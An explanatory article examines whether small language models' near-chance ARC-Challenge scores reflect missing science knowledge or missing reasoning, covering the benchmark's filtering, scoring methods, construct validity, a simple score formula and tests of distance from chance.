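# Near-chance scores of small language models on ARC-Challenge: missing knowledge or missing reasoning

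## ARC-Challenge and how small models are tested on it

The Allen Institute for AI published the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) in 2018 to test question-answering programs. It contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Its harder part, ARC-Challenge, has 2,590 questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Most questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The strongest language models of 2026 answer nearly all of them correctly, while many small models still score near chance.

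A near-chance score may mean that the model cannot reason, and people tend to read it as proof of this because the test has "reasoning" in its name. But a model can also fail a question about minerals because it never learned what "luster" means, or because the scoring method hid what it had learned.

### How a small model stores facts and answers questions

A language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. "Small" has no fixed meaning. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) covered models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It set the upper limit at 5 billion because most 7-billion-parameter models still ran in the cloud in 2024, and it predicted that the limit would gradually rise as devices gained memory.

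The model gets its facts from pretraining. Developers train it to predict each next token in a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, by adjusting its parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. If the corpus contains "Air pressure is measured with a barometer" in several wordings, the model gets better at predicting "barometer" in that place, and it stores the fact only as small changes to its parameters. A fact the corpus mentions five times affects the parameters much less than one it mentions fifty thousand times.

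Small models tested on ARC have been trained on very different amounts of data. *MIRA* (Luo, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of 0.14 billion parameters on 9 billion tokens. *Arkios* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) trained one of 1.04 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, and *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion.

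A model fresh from pretraining has had no chat training. If it reads an exam question, it may well continue with another exam question, since that is what exam papers do. Evaluators get around this by measuring probabilities instead of waiting for a reply. They place each answer option *a*, made up of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, after the question *q* and add up the log-probabilities:

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

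The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. For a question with four options, the model processes the question four times, each time with a different ending, and generates no text. It therefore can't work through intermediate steps in writing, so any inference the question requires has to happen inside the network as it processes the prompt.

Plain accuracy is computed from these totals. Every extra token can only lower an option's total, so long options start at a disadvantage. This matters on ARC-Challenge, where the options average 4.9 words but range from 1 to 39. Length-normalised accuracy corrects for this by dividing each total by the option's length, usually in characters. On the same test questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the Arkios model of Regmi and colleagues scored 34.1% by plain accuracy and 36.6% by length-normalised accuracy. A reported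 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. It also matters whether the evaluator scored each option separately, as described here, or put all the options in the prompt and had the model pick a letter.

### The questions and the two filters

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered the questions from 21 sources, mostly American state exams. One anonymous partner supplied 1,762 of the 2,590 Challenge questions, about two-thirds. The questions cover grades 3 to 9, roughly ages 8 to 13, and none depends on a diagram. The Challenge set leans towards the higher grades, with 41.4% of its questions from grade 8 and less than 13% from grades 3 and 4 combined.

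The other 5,197 questions form the Easy set. A question entered the Challenge set only if two simple programs both got it wrong. The two sets have similar grade distributions, with grade 8 accounting for 41.2% of the Easy set, so the Challenge questions are not simply the ones for older pupils.

One program was a retrieval solver, which in effect checked whether someone on the web had already written the answer in similar words. It used a standard search engine to search a web corpus of 50 billion tokens. For each option, it sent the question plus that option as a query and took the search engine's score for the best-matching sentence, provided it shared at least one meaningful word with the question and one with the option. The solver then chose the option with the highest score.

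The other program measured word association in the same corpus. It used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two expressions *x* and *y* occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability that both expressions appear in the same ten-word window, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they were independent. Suppose "barometer" appears in 100 of a million windows and "pressure" in 1,000. By chance, they would share an average of 0.1 windows. If they share 40, the ratio is 400 and the PMI, using the natural logarithm, is about 6. The solver split the question and each option into single words and short word groups, computed the PMI for every pairing of a question piece with an option piece, and chose the option with the highest average.

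Clark and colleagues illustrate the filters with two questions. One is "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", with the options speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The retrieval solver finds several sentences that state the answer, including the one about air pressure quoted above, and the association solver finds that "barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often. Both solvers choose correctly, so the question goes into the Easy set, although one correct solver would have been enough.

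The other question, from the Challenge set, is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. Retrieval fails because nobody seems to have written a sentence saying that luster can be determined by looking. Association favors wrong answers because "mineral" occurs unusually often with "hardness" and "mass".

The filter guarantees only that two shallow methods failed on each question. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their working definition of a hard question is an approximation. One of their examples from the Challenge set, "Which element makes up most of the air we breathe?", takes one fact, nitrogen. Presumably both solvers failed because so much text about breathing mentions oxygen. Other questions need several steps, such as working out the possible genotypes when a heterozygous pea plant is crossed with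 a homozygous one, or where a sidewalk will feel hottest on a clear day. The set mixes plain recall with inference, and Clark and colleagues presented ARC as a test of "knowledge and reasoning", although its name refers only to reasoning.

Small language models tend to learn common word associations early. Because of how the ARC-Challenge questions were selected, these associations often lead to wrong answers, so a model that relies on them can score below chance.

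### The first scores, and a corpus that contained most of the answers

The Challenge questions are split into 1,119 for training, 299 for development and 1,172 for testing. A few have three or five options instead of four, so blind guessing on the test set has an expected score of 25.02% rather than 25%.

None of the systems that Clark and colleagues tested in 2018 did significantly better than random guessing, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points either way. The best system, a neural model called DGEM that predicted whether a retrieved sentence supported an answer, scored 27.11%. BiDAF, a leading reading-comprehension model of the time, scored 26.54%, and TableILP, which reasoned over hand-structured tables of science facts, scored 26.97%. On the Easy set, DGEM scored 58.97%, BiDAF 50.11% and TableILP 36.15%.

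The paper attributes part of the result to how the systems retrieved text, rather than to an inability to reason. Nearly all of them began by fetching sentences with the same kind of search that had helped to define the Challenge set. Such a search favours sentences that resemble the question and passes over those that each match only partly but together would explain the answer. The systems then had to work from the retrieved sentences, which were often not much use for these questions.

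To help other researchers, the team released the ARC Corpus, a collection of 14 million science-related sentences from the web. They wrote about 100 query templates for 80 topics in the American elementary and middle-school curriculum, filled them in with lists of terms, ran the searches and split the resulting documents into sentences. They then added an earlier collection of dictionary definitions and simple encyclopedia articles. From a random sample of questions, they estimated that the corpus mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge set. The retrieval solver scored 20.26% when it searched this corpus.

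One of their examples shows how both numbers can be true. A question asks what happens to the mass and weight of a rocket once it escapes Earth's gravity. No sentence in the corpus describes that situation, but several come close, including one about how your weight would change on the Moon while your mass stayed constant. A person could answer the question from that sentence, but the solver can miss it because it matches words, and the sentence doesn't mention a rocket or an escape.

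So a program can score no better than guessing even when the text it draws on contains what the questions need. This may also happen with a language model, but the 95% figure can't be assumed to hold for its pretraining corpus. The figure comes from an informal analysis, and "mentions relevant knowledge" is a looser standard than "states every fact the answer depends on". Some of the questions also rest on common sense that people rarely write down. And the ARC Corpus came from searches built around the school curriculum, whereas a small model's pretraining text may be a slice of the general web with far less about minerals.

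### Where scores stand now

Frontier models "often perform near ceiling" on ARC-Challenge, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems with the underlying models, and it included ARC-Challenge partly because any drop from such high scores is easy to notice. Developers have largely stopped reporting ARC-Challenge scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the published scores of 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025, and the later models have no scores for some early benchmarks, including ARC.

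Whether a test is saturated depends, though, on which models are being compared. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the top-performing models and their scores approach its ceiling. A benchmark can meet that definition and still separate weaker models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) similarly holds that a test can still be informative when the best two or three models reach 95%, and becomes obsolete only when most models pass 90%. Small models score far below 90% on ARC-Challenge, and researchers still use it to test them, as Luo and colleagues did with their MIRA model in November 2026.

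The scores below come from Weller and colleagues, who tested a range of small models using the same procedure, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that the models had to answer from stored knowledge.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-Challenge (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 29.1 | 5.0 |
| Ettin-150M | 150 million | 28.6 | 11.2 |
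| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 24.0 | 0.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 37.6 | 18.4 |
| Ettin-400M | 400 million | 33.6 | 18.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 24.7 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-1B-0724 | about 1 billion | 32.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 billion | 36.2 | 24.9 |
| Ettin-1B | 1 billion | 39.7 | 29.3 |

Size alone does not explain the scores. Pythia-410M sits at chance, while the slightly smaller SmolLM2-360M is almost 13 points above it. The two models also differ in training data, training length and design details, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap. Models that know more facts, as measured by TriviaQA, mostly do better on ARC-Challenge. But OLMo-1B gets almost nothing on TriviaQA and 32.3% on ARC-Challenge, so either the relationship is loose or one of those two scores reflects something other than knowledge.

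The same ambiguity applies to the higher score that Regmi and colleagues report. Their model beat the published ARC-Challenge scores of three models of similar size, including Pythia-1.4B at about 26%, after far less training than any of them. They attribute part of the lead to their corpus, which was mostly educational web pages and so resembled school science, rather than to greater general ability. This is plausible, but they did not train a second model on different text to check it.

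Some models trained specifically to reason also score near chance. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. Gemma-4-26B-A4B got 92.2% and the smaller Gemma-4-E2B got 76.2%, but Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a small model that Microsoft trained specifically to reason, got 24.8%. Its larger sibling, Phi-4-Reasoning, got 27.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B also did slightly worse than the smaller Qwen3-8B, 38.4% against 40.4%. Models of this kind seem unlikely to lack both the science knowledge and the reasoning of a 13-year-old. A problem in how the evaluators prompted the models or extracted their answers seems at least as likely, although the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

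### Three gaps behind the same wrong answer

A small model might pick "hardness" in the earlier mineral question. To get the question right by more than luck, it needs to have stored the fact that luster is the way a mineral's surface reflects light. It also helps to have stored that testing hardness means scratching the mineral and that finding its mass takes a balance. The model then has to connect these facts with the phrase "just by looking".

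A model has a coverage gap if its pretraining corpus lacks a fact or procedure it needs, or includes it too rarely for the model to learn it. For example, the pea-plant question requires the method for working out a genetic cross, and a corpus without worked crosses gives the model little to learn it from.

A learning gap occurs when the corpus explains luster often enough for some models to learn it, but this model has not retained it. The model may have too few parameters, or its training may have stopped too early.

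If the model has the facts, or reads them in the prompt, and still cannot infer "luster" from them, it has a capability gap. Of the three, this is what people usually mean when they say that a model cannot reason.

A small model may not know the word "luster", may have half-learned the composition of air, and may be unable to work out a genetic cross even when given the method. All three gaps produce the same "hardness" and the same zero on a question. The test score adds up 1,172 such results, and a model may fail different questions for different reasons. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid this problem in their own benchmark by using abstract logic, where stored facts don't help. ARC-Challenge does not separate knowledge from reasoning in this way. A score near 25% therefore doesn't show which gap, or what mixture of them, is responsible, or how much of the score comes from how the evaluators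 posed the questions or how the filters selected them.

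## How missing knowledge hides reasoning in the score

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or perseverance directly, so they give people tasks, count the correct answers and infer the trait from the count. They call such a trait a construct. Construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955, is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Reasoning is also a construct, and a low ARC-Challenge score is evidence about it only if other causes of failure are unlikely.

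### What a claim about reasoning has to rule out

Testing specialists used to sort validity into kinds. A test had content validity if its tasks covered the subject, and criterion validity if its scores matched some outcome, such as later grades. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that there is only one kind, construct validity, and that establishing it takes several lines of evidence. On this view, the fact that the ARC questions come from real school exams supports reading a score as a measure of school science, but it is little evidence that the score measures reasoning in particular. Messick also held, in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it.

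A pupil who is good at mathematics but still learning English may fail a mathematics exam because its wording is too difficult. Testing specialists call this construct irrelevance, meaning that something other than the skill being tested affects the scores. Similarly, missing science facts could lower a model's score on a reasoning test even if the model reasons well.

Michael Kane, another testing specialist, turned the general idea into a procedure. Whoever wants to draw a conclusion from a score first writes the conclusion down, then lists the assumptions that lead from the score to it, and then checks them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this procedure to machine learning and put it in one line:

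$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here *M(F)* stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for the additional assumptions and *I* for the inference. Kane compares such an argument to a bridge, which is unusable if a single span is missing. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, the researcher has to draw a narrower conclusion.

Suppose a small model scores 26% on ARC-Challenge and someone infers that it cannot reason about grade-school science. That inference holds only if the scoring method let the model show what it had learned, the questions require reasoning, and the model knew the facts needed to answer them. If it did not know those facts, the inference fails, however carefully the evaluator measured the score. The score may still be a good predictor of how the model would do on more questions of the same sort, which is much easier to establish.

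Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a case from sociology where people were tempted to draw a similar conclusion from low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average and 1 means perfect, the best score was 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship, the highest for any outcome.

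The poor predictions would show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the data contained what a good predictor needs, and there was reason to doubt that. The survey had 12,942 variables, a lot for so few families. When other researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found influences that the survey had missed. For instance, one girl had better grades than predicted, which a strong social network outside her immediate family helped to explain. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor. A near-chance ARC-Challenge score calls for the same caution, because the model may not have stored the information it needs to answer the questions.

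People who build benchmarks for language models often don't check that they measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, 18.5% of which set out to measure reasoning. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and nearly half of those that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition.

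They recommend testing models directly on the world knowledge that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, then adjusting the scores. They apply the same thinking to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where arithmetic errors can lower a score that is supposed to reflect reasoning. They suggest that a model could give its answer as an expression and leave the calculation to the scoring program. For ARC-Challenge, the equivalent would be a companion test of the facts behind each question, which the original release did not include.

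A companion test would be useful only if evaluators published results for each question, because a total score cannot show whether the model failed the questions whose facts it lacked. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for such releases in general, on the grounds that benchmark documentation often doesn't state explicitly what the benchmark is meant to measure and provides little evidence about individual questions.

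Total scores can still provide some evidence when there are several tests to compare. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two criteria from Cronbach and Meehl's time. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If ARC-Challenge mainly measured reasoning, its scores should correlate more with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on a pure knowledge test.

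Half of this comparison is possible with the nine small models from Weller and colleagues whose scores appear earlier. Their scores on ARC-Challenge and on the quiz questions of TriviaQA have a correlation of about 0.87, which is high for a supposed reasoning test and a quiz. This doesn't settle much, because there are only nine models, several come from the same families, and longer training on better text probably improves both scores.

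### What the questions demand

The effect of missing facts on a model's score depends on how many facts a question needs and what the model has to do with them. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 Challenge questions into types of knowledge and reasoning, but they gave an example of each type instead of a definition and called the resulting proportions approximate.

Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, tried to classify the questions more carefully. They defined seven types of knowledge and nine types of reasoning, then had ten annotators label 192 Challenge questions, with at least three annotators per question. Annotators could give a question several labels in order of importance.

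The most common knowledge label was "basic facts", which a majority of annotators chose for 69 questions, compared with 33 for "causes" and 19 for "experiments". The question about which element makes up most of the air is their example of a basic fact. The most common reasoning labels were "question logic", "linguistic matching" and "explanation". Question logic applies when a question makes sense only together with its options, as in "Which item below is not made from a material grown in nature?" Linguistic matching means lining up the wording of the question with that of a known fact.

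"Multihop reasoning", which means combining at least two separate facts, is probably closest to what people mean when they call ARC-Challenge a reasoning test. The annotators' instructions used the luster question as the example. A majority chose this label for only 6 questions, and the choice was never unanimous. The count is low partly because annotators were instructed to give most other labels precedence, so it understates how many questions take more than one step.

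The annotators agreed much more about knowledge than about reasoning. Boratko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.342 for the knowledge labels, which they call good and many researchers would call fair. They report −0.683 for the reasoning labels, but this can't be right, because kappa cannot fall below −0.5 with three annotators per question, and the minimum is closer to zero with more annotators. The raw counts are a better guide, with all annotators agreeing on the main type of knowledge for 64 of the 192 questions and on the main type of reasoning for 27.

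Disagreement on this scale complicates using ARC-Challenge to measure reasoning, because people who looked closely at the questions could not agree on what reasoning they require. Some of the disagreement may be about which label to put first. But Boratko and colleagues also point out a deeper difficulty, which is that the reasoning a question requires depends on which facts a person knows. Their example is a question about how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. Someone who knows that trees change solar energy into chemical energy only has to match the wording. Someone who knows this about plants in general also needs to know that trees are plants, and has to put the two facts together.

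They also ran six older question-answering systems on the labelled questions. On questions whose main knowledge type was "basic facts", the systems scored between 19.2% and 29.5%. These scores are near chance on questions that mostly require recall, although the way the Challenge set was selected would also have lowered the scores.

*WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018), a collection of written explanations for science exam questions, is the best source for the number of facts per question. It breaks the explanation for each of 1,680 elementary-school questions into simple sentences, such as "Water is a kind of liquid". The explanations average 6.3 sentences, compared with 4 in an earlier study of 432 questions.

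The count depends on how much the reader already knows. One of Jansen and colleagues' questions asks which characteristic would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A science teacher needs only the reminder that bark is a protective covering. A nine-year-old may also need to hear that thicker things resist damage better, and a five-year-old may need to hear as well that fire harms trees and that protecting something means preventing harm. They wrote for a reader who knows even less than the five-year-old, which helps explain why their count is so high.

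*WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) extended the collection to 5,114 questions from ARC, up to middle-school level. The average explanation has 5.6 facts, and the longest have 16. Annotators labelled each fact by its role. One question reads "As water starts to freeze, the molecules of water", and the right ending is "decrease in speed". The two central facts are that freezing turns a liquid into a solid by reducing its heat energy and that molecules move more slowly as the temperature falls. Two more facts connect these principles to the case: water is a substance, and temperature is a measure of heat energy. The fifth fact, that slowing down means decreasing in speed, is what Xie and colleagues call "lexical glue". They describe this type as an artefact of their format, which requires every fact to share words with another fact, the question or the answer.

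An average explanation has 2.4 central facts, 1.6 connecting facts and 1.3 pieces of glue, which comes to 4.0 facts per question without the glue. Four is therefore a reasonable starting value, but it is rough because the average covers Easy and Challenge questions together and includes facts so elementary that even a weak model may have them.

### A formula for the score

With a number of facts per question, it is possible to work out how far missing knowledge alone could push a score down. Suppose every question needs *m* facts, and the model knows each of them with probability *c*, independently of the others. The probability that it knows all of them is then *c* multiplied by itself *m* times, or *c*<sup>m</sup>. Suppose also that a model with all the facts reasons its way to the right answer with probability *r*. It then solves a fraction *rc*<sup>m</sup> of the questions. On the rest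 it guesses among four options and gets a quarter right. The expected score *S* is:

$$S = r\,c^{m} + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - r\,c^{m}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\, r\, c^{m}$$

A model that knows 40% of the facts knows all four facts needed for a question only 2.56% of the time (0.4⁴ = 0.0256). Even if its reasoning never fails and it guesses on the other questions, its expected score is 26.9%, which is within the 2.5-point margin of error around chance and so looks like guessing.

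| Share of facts known (*c*) | Chance of knowing all four | Score with perfect reasoning (*r* = 1) | Score if reasoning works half the time (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| 0.6 | 13.0% | 34.7% | 29.9% |
| 0.7 | 24.0% | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| 0.8 | 41.0% | 55.7% | 40.4% |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 74.2% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

A model's expected score is above 27.5%, the top of the guessing range, only if *rc*<sup>4</sup> is greater than 0.025 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.033. With perfect reasoning, *c* must be above about 0.43. Below that, the test can't reliably distinguish a perfect reasoner from a model that doesn't reason at all. For a perfect reasoner, going from knowing 40% of the facts to knowing 90% raises the expected score from 26.9% to 74.2%.

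The formula also shows why higher scores are hard to interpret. A score determines only the product *rc*<sup>4</sup>, and many combinations of knowledge and reasoning give the same product. Ettin-1B, the best of the nine small models mentioned above, scored 39.7%. If the formula held exactly, that score could come from a perfect reasoner that knows about 67% of the facts, or from a model that knows every fact and reasons correctly about 20% of the time.

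The result depends heavily on *m*. If each question needs two facts, a perfect reasoner scores above the guessing range once it knows 18% of the facts the test requires. If each needs six, which is close to the full WorldTree count, the threshold is 57%. For questions that need a single fact, like the one about nitrogen, it is about 3%, so a perfect reasoner would have to lack almost all the facts to score near chance on a test of such questions.

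### How well the assumptions hold

The formula wrongly treats facts as independent. Xie and colleagues found that a small number of facts recur often (the fact that an animal is a kind of organism appears in 179 explanations), while many others appear in only one. A model probably knows the common facts and lacks many of the rare ones. It also probably learns related facts together, since text that explains freezing tends to explain melting too.

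For the same average knowledge, a model scores higher if its knowledge is concentrated in some topics. Suppose a perfect reasoner knows 70% of the facts behind half the questions and 10% of those behind the other half. Its average is still 40%, but its expected score is 34.0% instead of 26.9%, because it gets a fair number of questions right in the topics it knows well. Even a split of 50% and 30% gives 27.6%, just outside the guessing range. A model with such uneven knowledge can therefore score above chance even when its average is below the 0.43 threshold.

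Differences between the facts within one question have the opposite effect. If each question needs two common facts that the model knows 90% of the time and two rare ones that it knows 20% of the time, the average is 55%. A perfect reasoner would score 31.9% if it knew all four facts at 55%, but it scores 27.4% with this mixture, because one missing fact is enough to stop it from working out the answer. The formula can't determine which effect is larger for a real model, so that has to be measured.

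The assumption that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't is also too simple. A half-learned fact may make the model slightly more likely to choose the right option. A model with three of the four facts may also do better than guessing. Or it may have stored the conclusion itself, as with the redwoods, and need only that one fact for a question whose written explanation lists four. These effects would all tend to raise scores above what the formula predicts. But a model can also fail to use a fact it learned in one wording when the question uses another.

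The assumption about guessing matters most for scores near chance. A model without all the facts may still be able to rule out an option. If it could eliminate one wrong answer on every question, it would score 33.3% by guessing among the remaining three, without solving any. With the same elimination, the perfect reasoner with 40% of the facts would score 35.0%. A score well above chance can therefore come from partial knowledge, with little of the inference the questions were meant to require.

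But a model can also favor wrong options, as did the two programs that filtered the Challenge questions. Suppose a small model tends to choose the same wrong options when it lacks the facts, and gets 20% of those questions right instead of 25%. A perfect reasoner would then need to know about 55% of the facts to score above the guessing range, compared with 43% under the original assumption.

The formula shows that, under plausible assumptions, a model can reason perfectly and still score near chance. It should not be used to estimate a particular model's reasoning from its score. Anyone who claims that a model scored 26% because it can't reason needs separate evidence that it had the facts.

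### Opportunity to learn

Educators call this requirement "opportunity to learn". In the 1960s, researchers comparing mathematics teaching across countries asked whether pupils had been given the chance to learn the material in the test, since pupils might do badly on a topic simply because their schools had not taught it yet. The idea later became important in American law.

In 1978 Florida began requiring pupils to pass a functional literacy test to get a high-school diploma. A group of Black pupils sued, in *Debra P. v. Turlington*. Many of the first pupils who had to take the test had started school under racial segregation, and a federal court postponed the requirement until the 1982–83 school year. In 1981 an appeals court ruled that Florida could not use the test to withhold diplomas unless it showed that the test covered what its schools actually taught. An official curriculum that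 listed the right skills was not enough, since teachers might not have reached them. Florida then gathered evidence from school districts, teachers, pupils and school visits. The trial court accepted this evidence in 1983 and the appeals court agreed in 1984, so the state could use the test.

A small language model whose pretraining corpus never explains luster is like a pupil whose school never taught it. In both cases, a wrong answer does not prove a lack of ability. Gaps in what the model was taught are easier to check if the developer releases the corpus, because a freshly pretrained model has learned only from that corpus and researchers can search it. A pupil also learns from parents, television and walks in the woods, and a survey of teachers cannot capture all of that.

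The two cases differ in other respects. The Florida judges had to decide whether the state was treating pupils fairly, although a pupil who had never learned to read a bus timetable couldn't read one, whoever was to blame. For a model, only the interpretation of the score is at stake. A teacher also explains a topic, sets exercises and corrects mistakes, while a fact may appear only twice in a model's training corpus, among billions of unrelated sentences, so finding it there doesn't show that the model had a fair chance to learn it.

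Science exams also rely on everyday knowledge that schools don't have to teach, such as the facts that metal shines and fur is warm. Xie and colleagues include such facts in their explanations because a machine hasn't learned them by growing up in the world. One of their questions is about fossil palm trees in rock near glaciers, and the explanation includes the facts that palm trees usually live in tropical areas and that trees are plants. The question is meant to test whether pupils know what fossils reveal about past climates. A small model may not know where palm trees usually live, which the exam's writers took for granted.

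### Whether knowledge belongs to the ability being tested

A serious objection is that this argument treats science knowledge as an obstacle to measuring reasoning, when the exams were written to test whether pupils had learned science. A pupil who reasons well but knows no science should fail a science exam. On this view, a low score is valid, and correcting it for missing facts would remove part of what the test is meant to measure.

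This view has some support, since ARC's creators presented the benchmark as a test of both knowledge and reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend adjusting for world knowledge only when a benchmark is not intended to measure it, and its creators' description implies that ARC is. If ARC is meant to measure competence in grade-school science, knowing what "luster" means is relevant.

A more radical form of the objection is that knowledge and reasoning can't be separated at all. In the redwood question, the facts someone knows determine which inferences they need to make. Similarly, Xie and colleagues see the same groups of facts keep appearing together in their explanations. They suggest that answering science questions may depend partly on familiar patterns within a subject, rather than on a general skill at connecting any fact with any other. If so, *c* and *r* in the formula are not independent,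 and a model that learned more about heat would also get better at reasoning about heat.

The first version of the objection seems right, but it changes the conclusion that a low score supports. A score of 26% then means that the model is bad at grade-school science under the test's conditions, but not necessarily at reasoning, because a composite ability can be low when either part is low. That is enough information for someone choosing a model to help children with homework, who has good reason to reject this model whatever the cause. A developer deciding whether to add science text to the corpus or change how the model learns to make inferences also needs to know which part is low.

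Missing knowledge is sometimes easy to tell apart from missing reasoning, but a question about a genetic cross between pea plants is a hard case. Pupils learn the method for working out a cross, so it could count as knowledge, but carrying it out is the sort of thing people mean by reasoning. Researchers who want to separate the two have to decide whether the method counts as knowledge or reasoning before they test the model, because that choice could change how they classify a wrong answer.

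## Testing whether the score differs from chance

It is worth calculating how far a near-chance score is from what guessing would produce before looking for its cause. The calculation is quick and requires no access to the model. Some small models turn out to score far below chance, which changes how to interpret the scores that look like guessing.

### The range that guessing produces

A program that picks an option at random has a probability *p* of getting a question right, which averages 0.2502 on the ARC-Challenge test set. The average is a good enough stand-in for every question, because Luo and colleagues count only 18 questions without exactly four options among the 3,548 in the Challenge and Easy test sets together. Over *n* questions, the program's score varies around *p* with a standard error of:

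$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2502 \times 0.7498}{1172}} \approx 0.0127$$

The standard error of a guesser's score is 1.27 percentage points. About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of the 25.02% average, between 22.5% and 27.5%. Subtracting 25.02 from a model's percentage score and dividing by 1.27 gives *z*, the score's distance from chance in standard errors.

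Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on different corpora in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, and two of their scores give very different results on this test. A model with 3.36 billion parameters, trained on the web corpus C4, scored 26.79%. It got 314 questions right, while a guesser would average 293, so *z* is about 1.4. Roughly one guesser in six would be at least that far from the average in either direction, so this score can't be distinguished from guessing. A model with 402 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, scored 17.83%. It got 209 questions right, 84 fewer than a guesser's average, so *z* is about −5.7, and fewer than one guesser in a hundred million would score that low.

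Of the nine small models in the earlier table, only the two Pythia models score inside the guessing range. The range is wider with fewer questions. For 500 questions it is 21.2% to 28.8%, which includes the 24.8% and 27.4% scored by the two Phi-4 reasoning models mentioned earlier.

A score inside the guessing range does not rule out some knowledge. A model that would get 27% right on an endless supply of similar questions would score inside that range about two times in three on a test of 1,172 questions. The 95% confidence interval around 26.79% runs from 24.3% to 29.3%, so that score is consistent with both pure guessing and a modest amount of knowledge.

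If a model has never trained on the ARC questions, an evaluator can narrow the range of scores expected from guessing by using all 2,590 Challenge questions instead of only the test set. Guessing then produces scores between about 23.4% and 26.7%. The evaluator has to leave out any questions used as worked examples in the prompt. Luo and colleagues, for instance, take 25 worked examples from the training questions for one of their prompts.

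### How a model can score below chance

The calculation tests whether a model's choices are unrelated to the right answers. A model that always chose the option whose last letter came earliest in the alphabet would probably score about the same as a guesser. A score of 17.83% means that the choices are related to the right answers, because something draws the model towards wrong options more often than guessing would.

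The way the Challenge set was selected probably explains much of this. Clark and colleagues report that the word-association solver they used as a filter scored 77.82% on the Easy test set and 2.03% on the Challenge test set, where it got partial credit for a few ties. Its score over both sets together is about 53%, so word association is a fairly good guide to school science questions in general. But a small model with similar associations will tend to make the same mistakes as the solver on the questions left after filtering.

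A fairly weak tendency to choose the association solver's answers would be enough to produce a score of 17.83%. If a model followed the solver on a fraction *f* of the Challenge questions and guessed on the others, its expected score would fall from 25.02% at *f* = 0 to 2.03% at *f* = 1, reaching 17.83% when *f* is about 0.31. At that point the model would choose the same option as the solver on nearly half of all questions, including matches from guessing, compared with a quarter for a pure guesser. This explanation is still an inference, but researchers could test it by rerunning the solver and counting the matches.

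The low score recurred across training runs. Kim and colleagues trained the 402-million-parameter model 16 times on 8.5 billion tokens, five times on different samples from each of three corpora and once on OpenWebText. Eleven of the 16 models scored below 22.5%, and the highest score was 24.4%. For each of the three corpora, two of the five models have identical ARC-Challenge scores, possibly because of a copying error, but leaving out one of each pair does not change the pattern.

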